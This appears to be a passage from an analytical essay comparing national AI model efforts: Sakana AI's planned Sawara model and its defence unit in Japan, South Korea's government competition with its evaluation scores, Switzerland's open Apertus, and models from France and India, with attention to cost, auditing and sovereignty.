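*Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports several reasons that Ha gave in an interview with TechCrunch. He said that most open-weight models are biased towards whoever made them, and that some might decline to discuss Japan or its politics. Government agencies often want to audit a model's training data, customise the model and run it on their own premises. Ha also said pre-training was the only thing Sakana AI still lacked to become a "full-stack company".

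Most of these needs do not require a model trained from scratch. An agency can run downloaded weights on its own premises, and post-training can correct some refusals and biases. Auditing is an exception, because outsiders cannot fully check training data that the original developer keeps secret. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reports that building Sawara from scratch will give Sakana AI control of the data and training methods.

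凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026) reports comments that Ha made to the broadcaster CNBC on 30 November. He called foundation models, the large general models on which developers build products, one of the fastest-depreciating assets in human history, but said that training one from scratch had become practical.

Rapid depreciation is a weaker reason not to train a model if replacements get cheaper. In a hypothetical case, a model that costs $120 million and stays useful for a year costs its owner $10 million a month. If later models cost $12 million each to train, replacing the model every year costs $1 million a month.

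Costs fall this way for a fixed level of performance, but not for frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028. Sakana AI's two main funding rounds, in 2024 and 2025, raised about $200 million each, which together would cover about 6% of that cost. The company can plausibly train a useful model for sensitive work, but it would need far more money to match the best American models.

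Sakana AI plans to publish the weights of a small version, Sawara Small, in spring 2027 if the work goes well. A larger model would follow later that year. The company has not disclosed either model's size. *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that development would start in November, while *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that pre-training of the small model starts in December. EconoTimes also reports that AI agents will help plan the training experiments.

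### The defence customer

On 27 November, Sakana AI established a subsidiary called Sakana Defense. It wants to develop AI for drones and for the command and control systems of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026). The company separated this work from the rest of its business to protect highly classified information.

The Defence Ministry plans to use Japanese-developed AI in the command systems, and a Sakana AI model is one of the candidates. The company therefore has a commercial reason to own a model, even if it doesn't outperform a foreign one. Sakana AI had already signed a research contract with the ministry in July on using AI to combine information from several sources.

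Ren Ito, who now runs the new unit, argued in June that AI sovereignty is about options rather than ownership. The unit's main prospective customer wants AI developed in Japan.

Sakana AI is a Japanese supplier with close American ties. It has taken investment from Citi, Salesforce Ventures and NVIDIA, and it has a strategic partnership with Google. This autumn it appointed a retired US admiral and a former CIA station chief as senior advisers. These ties could make the company reluctant to act against American wishes, though they do not let the US government shut off models that run on Japanese machines.

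### Did orchestration prove insufficient?

Sakana AI is now building its own large model, which it once argued against. When it announced its 2025 funding round, it described training another large foundation model from scratch as "reinventing the wheel". The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech* reported that Ha had also told the news agency AFP that a new company building a gigantic model had a low chance of success, "especially in Japan". Japan has few resources to run power-hungry data centres. In June Ito said that AI changes too fast for national models to be worthwhile. Sakana AI announced Sawara four months later, which suggests that it had found orchestration insufficient.

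Ha told CNBC that avoiding large training runs was one of the most strategic things the company did when it started three years ago. If training was a bad investment then and is a reasonable one now, the company could change course without having been wrong about orchestration.

Other evidence supports the view that Sakana AI always meant orchestration to be one layer. The company released its first Namazu models before it launched Fugu, so it was already adapting open models when it made the June claim. Its October plan still centres on combining models. The company wants to pre-train language models and world models, which predict how an environment will change, and have them work together on hard tasks. Ha says that Japan will continue to use American systems and that a domestic model alone will not end its reliance on foreign AI.

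The most likely explanation is that orchestration suits only some customers. A company that is allowed to send its data abroad can use Fugu and benefit from the strongest models on sale. A defence agency can't use Fugu for classified documents, because the models it uses run in other companies' data centres. Such an agency could run Sawara on its own machines, with or without an orchestrator.

This weakens the June claim, because Sakana AI offered its blueprint to nations as well as companies, and defence is one of the things nations most want to protect. It does not show that Fugu performs badly. The company has other reasons to train a model, including government contracts and its appeal to investors. Ha says the company has no plans to go public soon, but he expects it to eventually.

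A version of Fugu that used only Sawara, Namazu and other models on Japanese machines would be better evidence than any of these statements. Sakana AI could compare it with the ordinary version to measure how much performance Japan would lose without foreign services.

### South Korea's bet on large models

South Korea is paying companies to train their own models. Its science ministry started a national competition with five teams in 2025. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and the ministry plans to choose two winners early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

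The ministry is increasing its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It estimates that renting the chips for six months costs 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in total (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). At 1,400 won to the dollar, the total is about $86 million, just over 1% of the projected cost of a leading training run in 2028.

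LG has reached the opposite conclusion to Sakana AI's about how to compete with limited money. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG's AI institute, said that small models alone would not close the gap with the large American companies and that a much larger model was unavoidable (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). SK Telecom has also scaled up, from 519 billion parameters in its previous model to 688 billion in its latest.

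Ha argues that intelligence comes from scarcity. At the October symposium, he described an experiment from about ten years ago in which an AI designed a walking robot. The AI produced a robot that walked like an insect when it had to keep the body small and save energy, but without those limits it produced a giant with no brain that fell towards the goal. This is weak evidence about language models, because a walking robot needs none of the broad knowledge that developers expect a large language model to learn.

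The ministry's August evaluation tested more than raw performance. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported the marks.

| Team | Model | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
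| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif even though its model had the best benchmark results. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which the ministry called the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index and Fable 5 scored 60. Some people suspected competitors had tuned their models for the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

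The other Korean models were further behind. The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and SK Telecom earned about 8.8 of those 25, which implies an index score of around 35. The ministry still ranked SK Telecom first because experts and users rated its model more highly than Motif's. A government choosing a national model may reasonably care more about whether people can use it than about where it ranks on a leaderboard.

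South Korea's competition will choose two winners from four models, including Motif's, but an orchestrator could use the models together. Before choosing, South Korea could test whether they solve different tasks. The gain might be small, though. Li and colleagues found that adding a weaker model to a stronger one often lowered accuracy, and a gap of 12 index points is large.

The government is also considering a separate programme for frontier-level models, which could change or absorb the current competition. Lee links the government's interest in such a programme to growing global competition.

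### Switzerland's open model

Switzerland has prioritized openness over size. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the Apertus language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the larger about a tenth the size of SK Telecom's model. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes training on more than 1,000 languages and releasing the training data and code along with the weights.

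An outside agency can therefore audit Apertus the way Ha says Japanese agencies want to audit their models. Another country could also repeat the training and change the data, which it cannot do when a developer publishes only the weights.

The developers call Apertus competitive with the leading open models of its size, which is a modest claim because the strongest open-weight models are much larger. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that people had downloaded it more than four million times, though download counts are a poor measure of use because one organisation can download a model many times. It also found that people had put Apertus to practical use, but that weaknesses on important tasks still limited its competitiveness.

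This year's version, Apertus 1.5, added reasoning, longer inputs and the ability to process more than text. In September the Swiss company Proton made it available in its AI assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, explains that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Commercial developers get such feedback constantly, so a public research project starts with a disadvantage that more computing power would not remove.

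### France, India and the June order

The French company Mistral AI also trains its own models. It publishes the weights of some and sells access to others. In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, led a €1.7 billion investment in the company. Three months later, Mistral published Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters.

In March 2024, India's government approved a national AI programme worth about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion), which covers much more than models. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to train a national model, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

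If South Korea's ministry was right about Motif 3, every French, Indian and Swiss model on Artificial Analysis's index scored below 47 in August. The table compares the five countries' choices.

| Project | Main choice | Money | Standing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI, Japan | Combines foreign models, adapts open ones and is starting to train from scratch | Two funding rounds of about $200 million each, and public support | Namazu Small beat a larger NVIDIA model on average | Fugu and Namazu began before the June order. Sakana AI announced Sawara afterwards. |
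| National competition, South Korea | Trains its own models | 120 billion won for six months of chips | Best model scored 47 | Began in 2025. The frontier-level plan is newer. |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Trains its own fully open model | Public universities and a public supercomputing centre | Below 47, with weaknesses on important tasks | Began before the order. |
| Mistral, France | Trains its own models | €1.7 billion investment round in 2025 | Below 47 | Began before the order. |
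| Sarvam, India | Trains its own models | Part of a $1.25 billion programme | Below 47 | Began before the order. |

Most of these projects started before the June order, so it cannot explain why they began. Six months before the order, *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Swiss observers expected improvements to Apertus and the pursuit of technological sovereignty to shape 2026. Only Sawara began after the order, but the reasons Ha gave TechCrunch concern bias, auditing and defence. Japanese agencies would have had those needs even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

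These governments and companies evidently think they need more than access to several foreign models. They have not rejected combining models, however, because others can add every open model they publish to their own pools. For example, a Canadian ministry could combine Apertus with Mistral Large 3 today and test Sawara Small as a third model next year.

Training domestic models also leaves a country dependent on foreign chips. South Korea's national teams use Nvidia's B200s, so the American government could still slow their next models by restricting chip sales. The ministry praised Upstage partly for working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, which might eventually give the country a second source of chips.
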